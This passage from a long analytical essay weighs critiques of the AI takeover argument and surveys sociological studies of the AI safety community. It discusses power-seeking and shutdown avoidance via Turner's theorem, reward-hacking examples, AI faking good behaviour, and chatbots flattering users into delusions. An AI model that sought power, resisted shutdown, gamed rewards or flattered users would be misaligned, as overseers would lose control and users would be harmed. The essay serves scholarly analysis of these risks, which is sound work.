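| People live well for a billion years but never reach mature technology | Catastrophe | Fine |
| Posthumans with good lives replace ordinary people | Possibly fine | Catastrophe |

Torres objects to the last two rows, and the objection is serious. In the Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres distinguishes the death of our species from its death without posthuman descendants, and accuses Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares of caring only about the second while they warn the public about "human extinction". People who ask for help in preventing extinction should say whether they would mind the outcome in the last row. But misaligned takeover belongs in the first two rows, and someone can reject everything Bostrom hopes for and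 still agree with him about those.

Other people use the term "existential risk" in ways that owe even less to transhumanism. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* calls Bostrom's definition idiosyncratic and says that writers more often use the term for human extinction scenarios. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, an entry on a website for AI safety research, gives human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as its examples, though it also quotes Bostrom. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys rival definitions and asks whether to define the loss in terms of expected value or potential. Either definition would let readers decide what is valuable, so someone who values only ordinary human lives could use it.

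### What "alignment" means

Torres's second premise fits current usage badly. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects three academic definitions of alignment or misalignment. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call an AI's goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. Joe Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if it is unintended and comes from problems with the system's objectives. Leonard Dung calls a model aligned if its goals match the ones its designers want it to have. For a general audience, Ethics Unwrapped's *ai ethics if someone builds it will we all die* describes the alignment problem as getting advanced AIs to act in line with human interests. None of these definitions mentions posthumans or existential catastrophe.

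Two cases show the difference. Thorstad imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which is misaligned in the ordinary sense although no utopia depends on it. Now suppose that a superintelligence's designers tell it to keep human life on Earth much as it is for ever, and it does. It is aligned by Dung's definition but badly misaligned by Torres's, because it has closed off the posthuman future.

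Torres could reply that the argument is about what the founders meant, and the evidence about Yudkowsky is strong. Truthdig quotes MIRI, which Soares directs, as writing in a 2024 report that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". It also quotes Yudkowsky telling the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he doesn't worry about being replaced by a better organism, but does worry that "the organism won't be better". So Torres is right about what Yudkowsky hopes to do with an aligned superintelligence. But that hope isn't part of what "aligned" means, because a person's purpose in wanting something doesn't define it.

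### The argument for takeover, premise by premise

Even if Torres were right about both words, the argument that AI will take over doesn't depend on either of them. Thorstad sets out Carlsmith's version, which has six premises and a deadline of 2070. Without the deadline, and with some of the steps merged, it resembles the basic four-step argument but keeps the prediction that AI would win apart from the judgement that this would be terrible:

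1. People will build AI systems capable enough to take control from humanity.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that differ from what people want.
3. Power helps with most goals, so some of these systems will seek it at humanity's expense.
4. Human oversight will fail to stop them.
5. It would be terrible if they succeeded.

The first four premises are predictions, and their truth doesn't depend on anyone's values. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) describes people who want autonomous AI to displace humanity. They could accept all four predictions and welcome the result.

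Only the fifth premise depends on values, and they don't have to be unusual. Most people would consider it terrible for everyone to die or to lose all say over their lives. Thorstad lists some ways philosophers can deny even this. Creating happy people may not make the world better, in which case nothing is lost if they never exist. Our descendants might mostly suffer. Or our posthuman replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are. The last idea is transhumanist, and it is a reason to worry *less* about AI replacing us.

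A transhumanist background may still make the first premise easier to believe, as it probably did for Yudkowsky, but there are now ordinary commercial reasons to believe part of it. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points out that companies want "AI employees" who can act as independently as human ones, and are spending billions of dollars to make AIs better at such work. The second premise also leaves open *whose* wishes count as what people want, a question that AI ethics scholars often raise. The answer matters a great deal for deciding what a good AI should do, but a machine with a goal that nobody wanted is misaligned no matter whose wishes count.

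Torres, who rejects transhumanism, accepts much of this argument. In Truthdig, Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone by default, much as we destroy ant colonies in the way of a new road. But Torres thinks we are nowhere near superintelligence. Torres is also more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about control, and thinks nobody could maintain it over a system that keeps rewriting itself. The article quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares the hope of permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine.

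Torres also uses the third premise against the transhumanists. Some of them say ordinary humans could live alongside posthumans, a position Torres calls the coexistence view and finds implausible. Torres argues that humans would soon die out because they would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted for their own purposes. The argument for expecting an AI takeover is the same, with AI in place of posthumans.

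### How likely takeover is and how much it matters

Longtermism becomes relevant to the question of how much effort preventing takeover deserves. The probability of takeover depends on the four predictions, but its priority also depends on how bad it would be, how much anyone can do about it and what else the money could buy.

Bostrom did not always keep the likelihood of a risk separate from its importance. In 2013 he wrote that perhaps the strongest reason for judging existential risk significant was "the extreme magnitude of the values at stake". By "significant" he probably meant that the risk matters more, since he went on to say that even a small probability could be important in practice. If he meant that the risk is likely, he was mistaken, because higher stakes do not make a disaster more probable. Still, a reader who constantly hears how much is at stake could easily conclude that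 disaster is probable.

In the same paper, Bostrom estimates how many future lives are at stake by supposing that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That gives 10¹⁸ years of life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, without any space travel or digital minds. The table shows how many lives, on average, a project would save by slightly reducing the chance of a takeover that kills everyone.

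| Reduction in the probability of takeover | Counting only the 8 billion people alive now | Counting 10¹⁶ future people as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | 10 trillion |
| One in a billion | 8 | 10 million |

Suppose a charity could use the same money to buy mosquito nets and save 200,000 lives. If the AI project reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it does forty times as much expected good as the nets, even for a donor who doesn't care about future generations. If it reduces the risk by one in a billion, that donor would strongly prefer the nets, while the longtermist would strongly prefer the AI project. The two donors disagree when the reduction is between about one in 50 billion and one in 40,000. They both fund the AI project if the reduction is larger than that, and both buy nets if it is smaller.

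So the longtermist premise decides the matter only when a project changes the risk by very little for its cost. One researcher will hardly ever reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but one researcher also costs far less than a billion dollars. If 10,000 people together achieve that reduction, each lowers the risk by an average of one in ten million, which still amounts to 800 present lives in expectation.

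Brennan adds that philosophers in these movements mostly regard arguments from minuscule probabilities as a paradox to be solved. They call such an argument "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward that you can't quite rule out. Many of them also talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument past a certain point even when they can't say what is wrong with it.

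The critics still have a fair complaint, because longtermism makes a project against takeover very hard to reject, even though it doesn't make takeover more likely. Nobody can measure how much such a project reduces the risk. To justify funding it, a donor who counts only present people has to believe it reduces the risk by at least one in 40,000, which other people can dispute. A donor who counts 10¹⁶ future people needs a reduction of only one in 50 billion, and it is hard to see what evidence could rule that out.

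### Takeover compared with misuse and tyranny

If longtermist values are behind the emphasis on takeover, they should explain why it ranks above other risks, and for many kinds of misuse they do so quite well. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the biggest difference was between the two wars, though most people think it is between peace and the smaller war. His reason was that survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and go on for a billion years. With today's population, the larger war would kill 80 million more people and prevent all later generations. A terrorist who uses AI to make a terrible virus will probably leave survivors, while a superintelligence trying to kill everyone might not.

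The choice of which disasters to count can by itself create an emphasis on takeover. Suppose a woman gives a 6 percent chance each to a misaligned takeover, a disaster through misuse and a tyranny that uses AI. She thinks a takeover would be permanent, but that humanity would have a five in six chance of recovering from the misuse disaster and that the tyranny would have an even chance of eventually falling. If she counts every disaster, takeover is a third of the total risk. If she counts only existential catastrophes, takeover stays at 6 percent while misuse drops to 1 and tyranny to 3, so takeover becomes 60 percent of the total, even though her beliefs about AI are the same. Comparing estimates from the AI safety community with estimates from elsewhere therefore requires checking which outcomes each one includes as catastrophes.

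This works much less well for tyranny, because a tyranny that never ends is also an existential catastrophe. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be horrible, but that humanity could recover from it. Humanity could not recover from one that lasted forever. He described a small group that controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and forms a stable world government around the group's own peculiar values. The Alignment Forum also mentions permanent totalitarianism, which shows that the concern was not his alone.

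A longtermist could still say that a human tyrant would preserve more value than a machine with random goals, since the tyrant would at least want some people around. If permanent tyranny destroys half the value of the future and takeover destroys all of it, then takeover deserves twice the weight at equal probability. But this would only explain why someone cares more about takeover. To think takeover more *probable* than permanent tyranny, they need a belief about the world, such as that AI systems will be too hard to control for any human to stay in power for long. Bostrom did rank a flawed superintelligence as more likely than a repressive world government in the one list where both appear, but he gave no evidence for that order. The ranking may have been a hunch he picked up from his friends, but it was about probability, and his moral views don't imply it.

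### An objection to the content

Thorstad's paper is a good example of how to criticize the takeover argument without attacking the people who make it. Thorstad disputes the third premise, particularly the "instrumental convergence thesis", the idea that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as power, because those things help with almost any goal.

Thorstad thinks this thesis conflates claims of very different strength. An agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it achieve its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that does pursue power may not pursue much of it, just as Thorstad wants his monthly salary but doesn't want to rule the world. The takeover argument needs the strongest claim, that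 a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

Defenders often support this by pointing out how easily AI systems acquire the wrong goals. Researchers rewarded one simple agent for having few tomato plants that looked dry, and it learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts these cases but doubts that they scale up, because a system trained on nearly everything people have written is unlikely to misunderstand us so crudely. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

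Other defenders have tried to prove the point mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues (whose 2021 theorem Thorstad examines at length) consider an agent that moves between states. A reward function R gives each state a value, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. V\*(s) is the most the agent can collect in total if it starts in state s. They define the power of that state as

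Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)],

where the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction in front keeps the number finite when γ is close to 1. So a state has a lot of power if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals.

Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have at least as much power as states with fewer under most ways of reassigning the rewards, and that moving towards more options tends to be the best choice. An agent that has been shut down can only stay off. Suppose an agent could end up in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and each state gets a different reward at random. Shutdown gets the highest reward in one case out of four, and with a thousand states, in one case out of a thousand. Most such agents would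 therefore avoid shutdown, and Turner and colleagues conjecture that they would also gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

Thorstad replies that an agent that resists shutdown is not necessarily trying to disempower anyone. He also shows that the theorem's way of counting options has odd results. Suppose the designers replace the off switch with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. Dreamland has more options than the rest of the world, so by the theorem most agents would go there and stay. Either this is an easy solution to the problem, or the number of states is weak evidence of what an intelligent agent will want.

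Thorstad's deepest objection is that agents don't get their values at random. When he meets an old lady at a crossing, he could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of reassigning his values among these options would make him a criminal, but he helps her across because of his upbringing and his capacity to learn right from wrong. A superintelligence that has learned from reasonably good training might likewise have decent values quite reliably, however many terrible ones are mathematically possible.

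The best reply drops the random shuffle and relies on how AI systems are trained. Developers can reward only the behaviour they see, so training may teach a system what people approve of without making the system care about it. GPT-4o's answer about tumours shows that it can give the right answer. The journalist Sigal Samuel, in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, describes a case where that ability was not enough: chatbots have flattered some users into delusions and psychosis. Nobody trained them to do this, and ChatGPT, if asked, will answer that it shouldn't. AI agents' behaviour when nobody is asking them about ethics is much better evidence than their answers to hypothetical questions.

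Thorstad observes that no known example of a misdirected goal comes close to what a takeover would require. That is true of his examples, but they mostly come from systems too simple to take over anything, whatever their goals. He also demands more than is needed to justify worry. A 5 percent chance of takeover would not mean that "a wide range of intelligent agents" would attempt it, but it would still be among the worst dangers in the world. Thorstad answers that governments now spend real attention and money on this risk and should want a correspondingly strong argument. His paper greatly weakens the claim that takeover is nearly certain. It does much less to weaken the claim that takeover is likely enough to worry about, and the dispute over that claim depends on what training does to a system's goals.

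The strength of his objection doesn't depend on who invented the takeover argument. Torres's account of the founders could be right in every detail without weakening any of the first four premises. On the third premise, Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than to Thorstad.

### Argument or worldview

Samuel's own criticism is harder to place, because it concerns both the content of the takeover argument and the way people come to believe it. The article discusses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, which Samuel found alarmingly persuasive. Samuel then read writers who think AI is a normal technology like electricity, and they were persuasive too. Samuel trained in philosophy and is used to comparing arguments, but could hardly hold these two views in mind at once, as with the drawing that looks like a duck one moment and a rabbit the next. Samuel's explanation is that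 each view is a whole worldview, whose assumptions, evidence, methods of prediction and values fit together so tightly that a reader may not notice if one of them is faulty.

This applies as much to people who think AI is normal as to people who think it will kill us. It may also explain why the two camps rarely persuade each other. But a worldview can contain a good argument, and Samuel advises examining its parts separately. One part is Yudkowsky's belief that we need superintelligence to settle the galaxy, which he told Samuel is the only thing our species can bet on. A reader can reject this belief and still accept all five premises. The rest is mostly factual. Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first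 superhuman system.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book they are criticizing should, given its title, be full of evidence but isn't. They work at the AI company Mechanize and say their critics accuse them of destroying the world, so they are hardly neutral, but readers can check the complaint against the book.

The worldview charge is strongest against Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence. According to Samuel, Yudkowsky has put the odds of doom at 99.5 percent, and Soares says they are above 95 percent. Suppose the first premise is true, so someone builds a superintelligence, and doom then requires the next three premises. To reach 99.5 percent, a person must be about 99.8 percent sure of each of the three, given the ones before. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each gets only 73 percent. Yudkowsky could answer that many routes lead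 to the same disaster, and that listing the steps of one route makes the disaster seem less likely than it is. That is reasonable, but it supports 99.5 percent only if nearly every way of building a superintelligence ends badly, and the questions that Lawfare lists are still open.

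## Fieldwork and discourse studies of the AI safety community

The takeover argument doesn't need transhumanist values, but people in the AI safety community may still believe it for reasons other than its premises. Some may have worked through the premises, while others may have picked up the conclusion from colleagues who all accept it. Researchers have to study the people themselves to find out, because reading the argument more closely won't show why anyone believes it.

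### How to study a belief without ruling on it

Research on the AI safety community often uses the term *epistemic culture*, which means the habits, tools and arrangements by which a group comes to count something as known. The term comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who compared particle physicists at CERN with molecular biologists in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999). Both groups produced solid knowledge, but they worked differently. The physicists worked in huge collaborations, never saw the particles they studied and spent much of their effort on understanding the errors of their own detectors. The biologists worked at the bench in small groups, and when an experiment failed, they tended to vary the procedure until something worked, without finding out what had gone wrong.

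The political scientist Peter Haas popularized the other term, *epistemic community*, in 1992. He meant a network of experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging claims and a policy goal. One of his examples was the close network of scientists and officials who pressed governments to protect the ozone layer and were right about the threat to it.

STS researchers usually don't ask whether the beliefs they study are true. The classic reason comes from the sociologist David Bloor, who argued in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) that researchers should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Scholars had tended to use social causes only to explain mistakes, so they attributed astrology to people's upbringing but thought the stars themselves were enough to explain astronomy. True beliefs have social causes too, because people don't come to believe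 in a planet until somebody builds a telescope, learns to use it and persuades others to trust the result.

Researchers who take this approach set aside whether a belief is true, so they can't conclude that it is false.

### Four places where the community makes knowledge

The main study of this kind is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. It appeared in April 2024 in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's paper. The team asked how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself.

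Ahmed told Hendrix that the AI safety community had been a close-knit group on the fringes of AI events for years. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud, began to put large sums into the field, and Ahmed wanted to see what effect the money would have. On *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed explained that the team started with grants from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund to find out who worked on AI safety. Most of these people had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. Many had read the same few books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. But a grant was poor evidence that its recipient shared the funder's beliefs, because some professors took the money to get out of a term's teaching and never looked into what the funder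 stood for.

The team then examined four places where members of the community meet and produce knowledge.

**Web forums and career advice.** A student who worries about AI can join a campus group, read the forums and find a job through 80,000 Hours. Its advisers rate problems by importance, tractability (how far more work would help) and neglectedness (how few people are working on them). Ahmed says the advisers used to present existential risk from AI as the neglected problem, because everyone else was working on ethics. Favouring neglected problems steers people towards worries that outsiders don't share. In 2015 that would have favoured takeover, and today it may favour human power grabs. The forums could pass on the takeover emphasis more directly. On LessWrong, users whose posts have earned many points can cast heavier votes, so popular authors have extra influence over what newcomers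 read first.

On forecasting sites such as Metaculus, people estimate when human-level AI will arrive or how likely a disaster is, and they earn a reputation when their forecasts come true. This works well for elections. But a forecaster who gives AI takeover a 1 percent chance will never get credit for being right, because a takeover could always happen later, and nobody will be keeping score if it does. A good record on questions that resolve within months can therefore lead people to trust a forecaster's takeover estimate, even though no one can check it. Newcomers may adopt that estimate as their starting point.

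Ahmed told Overthink that researchers post work on the forums without peer review, and that others build on it very quickly because everyone feels the matter is urgent. A student who learns a technique for detecting deception in AI systems will probably also learn why the community wants one, and may never examine that reason separately. Students in most sciences learn this way. Ahmed thinks some of the results are useful, such as ways to mark machine-written text so that readers can identify it, but wonders why such ordinary work needs a story about saving the future.

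**Prize competitions.** In 2022 the FTX Future Fund put the chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control at 15 percent if AGI arrived by 2070, and offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that moved this figure far enough up or down. The fund collapsed before it could pay. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, held a similar contest the next year. One of its two first prizes went to Quintin Pope for attacking a comparison with human evolution that some takeover arguments rely on, and a second prize went to an essay that put the chance of AI learning to fake good behaviour by default below 1 percent. A competition can therefore reward dissent and still pass on the community's emphasis on takeover through its choice of question. The Future Fund's announcement also named concentration of power as a danger, but the fund offered prizes only for changing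 its estimates of the risk from loss of control and the date of AGI.

These are all ways the emphasis *could* spread, but Ahmed's team did not measure whether it does. They did not count how many members put takeover above misuse or tyranny, or ask the same people before and after they joined. They also chose not to examine neighbouring communities in depth, so they had no comparison group. They called the result an initial landscape, which is fair. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* later cited them for a culture that "drives much of today's research and policymaking", but they had not measured that influence either.

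Popular AI safety courses have more applicants than places, so a researcher could test whether the courses shape people's views on takeover. The researcher could ask all applicants how they divide AI risk between takeover and other dangers, then ask again a year later and compare those admitted with similar applicants who narrowly missed out. If the two groups still gave the same answers, the course would not be the cause of their views. Even the community's forums have been little studied, and *From paperclips to bombs* notes that LessWrong has received little academic attention.

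Ahmed found most interviewees very earnest, and not all of them were effective altruists or believed in longtermism. Some people in effective altruism T-shirts said they liked the community but didn't agree with all the ideas. (Some of these interviews may belong to a second project, on the daily work of alignment researchers, which Princeton CITP announced together with the first.) These observations complicate the claim of influence, because if people join for the company, they could pick up the worry about takeover without the philosophy. They would still be socially influenced, but more by friends and colleagues than by the seven movements' doctrines.

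### Seventeen interviews with insiders

If the AI safety community simply handed down its beliefs, its members should disagree little about takeover. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and found more opposition to the standard story than expected. McLean worked from a list of questions but let the conversations move beyond it, and asked people to give their own views rather than defer to others. One question was whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, how this would most likely happen.

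Misaligned takeover was the most common answer. Seven people accepted the story to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. McLean counted only views that people brought up, and not every topic came up in every interview, so the other eight did not necessarily disagree with it.

One of the two who rejected it was Alex Turner, whose theorem about power-seeking is among the best-known mathematical supports for the takeover argument. Turner said that AI systems had not turned out to be "literal genies" that always misread a request. If you ask a language model for a short program, it usually writes the one you had in mind, even if you don't spell out every condition. Turner still thought an AI takeover was possible, but only if a human ordered it.

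Nora Belrose thought takeover was less likely than a permanent, extreme concentration of wealth and power, putting the chances at about 1 percent and 5 percent. Gillian Hadfield worried that people would stop trusting banks, courts and each other once unreliable AI systems ran everything. Daniel Filan described an economy of machines in which people no longer have a role and end up in something like a wildlife park. It is hard to say whether this counts as a takeover, since nobody seizes anything. Richard Ngo expected the line between misuse and misalignment to blur.

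These people mostly knew the same books and forums but reached different conclusions, so the culture doesn't determine what its members think. But some described the kind of pressure that critics suspect. Four thought people in the field did too little independent thinking. Turner complained of "hero worship", and Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer to others without realising it. Nine thought the field relied too heavily on abstract arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Evan Hubinger defended the older theoretical work, saying that there had been no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, but that now "the best work to do is all empirical."

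Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought effective altruists had developed longtermism so that AI safety would rank first in their calculations. She said this in passing and offered no evidence. If she is right, the worry about AI came before the philosophy, which is the reverse of the claimed influence.

Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of these views is. Even if McLean had drawn 17 people at random and seven had accepted the takeover story, the true share in the community could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 67 percent. The sample wasn't random, because McLean looked for a variety of opinions and backgrounds, senior people, and people who were easy to reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, which probably made the field look less worried about takeover than it was. McLean also approached only people who already took existential risk from AI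 at least somewhat seriously.

A small sample can show that a view exists and what reasons people give for it. If only one in a hundred AI safety researchers rejected the takeover story, a random group of 17 would include two or more of them about once in eighty tries. McLean sought a varied sample, which made including them more likely, so this figure is only a rough guide. The dissent was probably not a fluke, but we can't estimate from this sample what percentage of researchers share it.

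McLean also had ties to the field. FAR.AI, which published the interviews, is an AI safety organisation, and its head, Adam Gleave, was one of the interviewees. If anything, this makes the criticism in the interviews more credible, since an AI safety organisation has little reason to exaggerate dissent and insularity in its own field.

### Reading what the community writes

Other scholars have studied texts about existential risk. The value of such a study depends a good deal on how the scholar chose the texts. Someone who picks quotations to illustrate a thesis will always find some. Using a search rule instead may turn up texts that contradict the thesis, and other people can repeat the search.

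Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) followed such a rule in *AI going rogue?*. In September 2024 they searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for papers on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. They found 233 results, or 188 without duplicates, and kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper and filled in a coding sheet on how its authors defined AI, how they handled time and probability, and what they assumed about the world around the technology.

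Bareis and colleagues were critical of the papers they reviewed. Many papers measured AI against humans, as though the two were rivals. A considerable share tied the loss of control to machines becoming conscious, sentient or autonomous, and tended to assume this would happen without showing how. Probability estimates were very common, and Bareis and colleagues think they make the papers seem more precise than is justified. Almost no paper discussed the chips, money, infrastructure or politics that any dangerous AI would depend on.

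The criticism about consciousness is fair to those papers, but the main argument for takeover, like Wiener's warning, doesn't depend on a machine being conscious. The complaint about chips and money partly reflects where the team looked, because much of the community's most detailed work on these subjects is in reports and on forums, which the two databases don't cover. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, for instance, tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive by estimating how much computing power it would need and when someone could afford it. In his interview with McLean, Ngo cited Epoch AI, which tracks the computing power and data behind AI systems, as a model of solid research.

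The 81 papers therefore aren't a sample of the AI safety community. They include a paper on AI and a Catholic theologian and several by critics. In one of these, an earlier paper, Thorstad argues that physical limits on hardware and falling research productivity make an intelligence explosion unlikely. Another is by Torres, whom Bareis and colleagues cite as a source for the claim that AGI might arrive without warning. Bareis and colleagues also give few counts, instead using phrases such as "many papers" and "almost no contribution", so a reader can't tell whether a fault appears in thirty papers or in sixty. But they published the full list, so readers can count for themselves.

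They conclude that these futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. This goes further than their data. A review of papers can show only that people have argued badly for these futures, and even eighty-one bad arguments would not show that the futures are implausible.

In *Talking existential risk into being*, Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) use the ideas of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas to assess what they call the existential threat argument. It holds that AGI smarter than humans is possible or even inevitable and could cause human extinction if nobody controls it. Habermas held that anyone who seriously asserts something also claims that it is true, that they are sincere, and that it is right by shared norms, and that a listener may challenge any of these claims. The three researchers conclude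 that the argument falls short on every one of these claims, and they fear that it will steer AI development towards the economic interests of a few.

This is a useful way to sort objections because it separates the charge that a claim is false from the charge that the speaker doesn't mean it. But it isn't a way of gathering evidence. The analysis proceeds through examples, and published texts can't settle whether thousands of people are sincere. Ahmed's impression that they are earnest is better evidence on that point because it comes from talking to some of them. Only the challenge to truth bears on whether AI might take over.

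*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) is the broadest and angriest of these accounts. Grba, an artist and scholar, connects speculation about AI with science fiction, religious longing, corporate interests and effective altruism, but does not use a search rule or a defined set of texts. Grba draws heavily on a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked on existential risk. They criticised the field for relying on one "techno-utopian" approach and for being very uniform in wealth, nationality and background. Their complaint is more specific, and a survey could test it.

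Grba objects to the content of the takeover argument, writing that there is no reason to think software built to pursue a set goal would come up with the idea of domination and adopt it as its ultimate purpose. But in the takeover argument, power is a means to other goals, so this objection does not address it.

### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

Scholars of religion were comparing expectations of AI with apocalyptic belief well before ChatGPT. Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) drew on popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and on time Geraci spent at a robotics institute. Geraci found a pattern familiar from ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which people feel trapped in a corrupt world and await a new one where they will live in perfected bodies. Kurzweil's hope of leaving biology behind closely fits this pattern. Beth Singler, an anthropologist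 of religion whose work is among the 81 papers, has studied "AI apocalypticism" as a set of stories. According to Bareis and colleagues, Singler argues that the advances people expect from AI already affect how they see themselves, and that the effect depends on which stories experts and laypeople tell.

The apocalyptic pattern fits the hope better than the fear of takeover, because somebody is saved in most apocalypses, but not in a takeover that kills everyone. Torres would answer that the hope and the fear belong to the same eschatology. That fairly describes Yudkowsky's beliefs, but it doesn't fit Belrose, Hadfield, or the people Ahmed met who did not accept longtermism.

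Grba borrows a test for religious language, which is to replace "superintelligence" with "magic" or "deity" and see whether the meaning changes. The meaning of some of Kurzweil's sentences hardly changes. But the meaning of a sentence like "human oversight will fail to stop the system" changes a great deal, because engineers can test oversight on a system but not on a deity.

Resemblance to a prophecy is weak evidence against a warning, because true and false warnings take the same form. Jonah told the people of Nineveh that their city would be overthrown, so they changed their ways and it was spared. People who warn about nuclear war or climate change also describe a catastrophe and ask everyone to change course to avoid it.

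It would be more revealing to see how believers behave when a predicted date passes. In 2024 Ahmed told Overthink about being curious what people who expected disaster or utopia within three to five years would say when the time was up, and whether they would have an excuse ready. Researchers could find out by collecting the dated predictions now and checking how many of the people who made them lower their estimates when nothing happens, and how many only move the date.

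### Every field has a culture

The most obvious reply to this research draws on STS itself: if physicists and biologists have epistemic cultures, then having one can't discredit a belief. AI ethics has an epistemic culture too. Bristow and colleagues say it grew out of work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and STS, while the alignment community has roots in control theory. They write that the two have distinct norms and in many cases have hardly interacted. AI ethics also has its own canon, conferences, career paths and funders. A sociologist could study it at the same four kinds of site and explain how its members learned to regard takeover as absurd.

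The special issue that published the paper by Ahmed's team would be a good first case for applying the critics' standard to their own work. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers about power that were struggling to get published elsewhere. Some earlier reviewers had found such papers too negative about the community or too ready to generalise about people. The contributors then reviewed one another's work, a process Metcalf described as unusual and "supportive". Critics who hold it against a LessWrong post that the author's friends read it first should hold this process against the special issue too, though friendly review doesn't make the work wrong in either case.

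The researchers don't always stay neutral, either. Ahmed's team set out to describe how a community produces its beliefs, but Ahmed also told Hendrix that policymakers were giving in to a "manufactured urgency" over risks that might never materialise. That may be correct, but it is a judgement about AI that a study of forums and prizes can't support.

STS researchers have a good reply, which is that some cultures' beliefs are tested more than others'. CERN is fairly closed to outsiders, but two large teams of its physicists searched for the Higgs boson with different detectors and could compare their results. Claims about AI takeover can't be checked this way, because nobody can repeat a takeover. A group that can do little to test its claims has to rely more on criticism from people who don't share its assumptions, and if it shuts them out, it loses its main protection against error.

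There is good evidence, much of it from members, that the AI safety community has often shut out outsiders. Eight of McLean's 17 interviewees called the field too insular. Some said colleagues had dismissed AI ethics because extinction seemed infinitely more important. Others said too much research appeared only on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where sharing is quick but the average quality is lower. Hadfield thought computer scientists misunderstood human values because they didn't consult social scientists, who see norms as something people work out together rather than a fixed list. Cotra faulted MIRI and others for keeping results secret. Elmore suspected that rationalists had wanted the field to be insular so they could work only with like-minded people. Two people mentioned off-putting jargon, which can make the field seem like a cult to newcomers.

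Disclosure is another weak point. When Ahmed presented the study at Princeton, a philosopher in the audience asked whether the community required authors to name their funders, as they must for research funded by tobacco companies. Ahmed told Hendrix that the community's habit was closer to the opposite, and that forum users had advised each other not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. An outsider who sees five organisations agree may therefore not realise that they share a funder and were founded by the same circle of people.

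The usual remedy would be more contact with universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that these researchers, by building a separate intellectual ecosystem, left behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) addresses the community's reliance on trust and reputation, which Ahmed's team had noted, and proposes a code of conduct requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and let others verify their claims. Such a code seems more promising than peer review alone. Bareis and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers because they expected better arguments there, but they found bold claims with little support. If they are right, journals have done little to check claims on this subject.

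Another remedy is for researchers to disclose their own backgrounds. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey and interview study of experts in both AI safety and AI ethics, states that its authors all come from computer and information science and that three of them also engage with technical AI safety. Readers can then judge what such a team might overlook, and could ask the same of a team made up entirely of critics.

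Insularity matters most when people point to how many experts agree. Agreement is worth less if the experts got their views from each other, and statisticians have a formula for how much less. If there are *n* people and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, their average opinion is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

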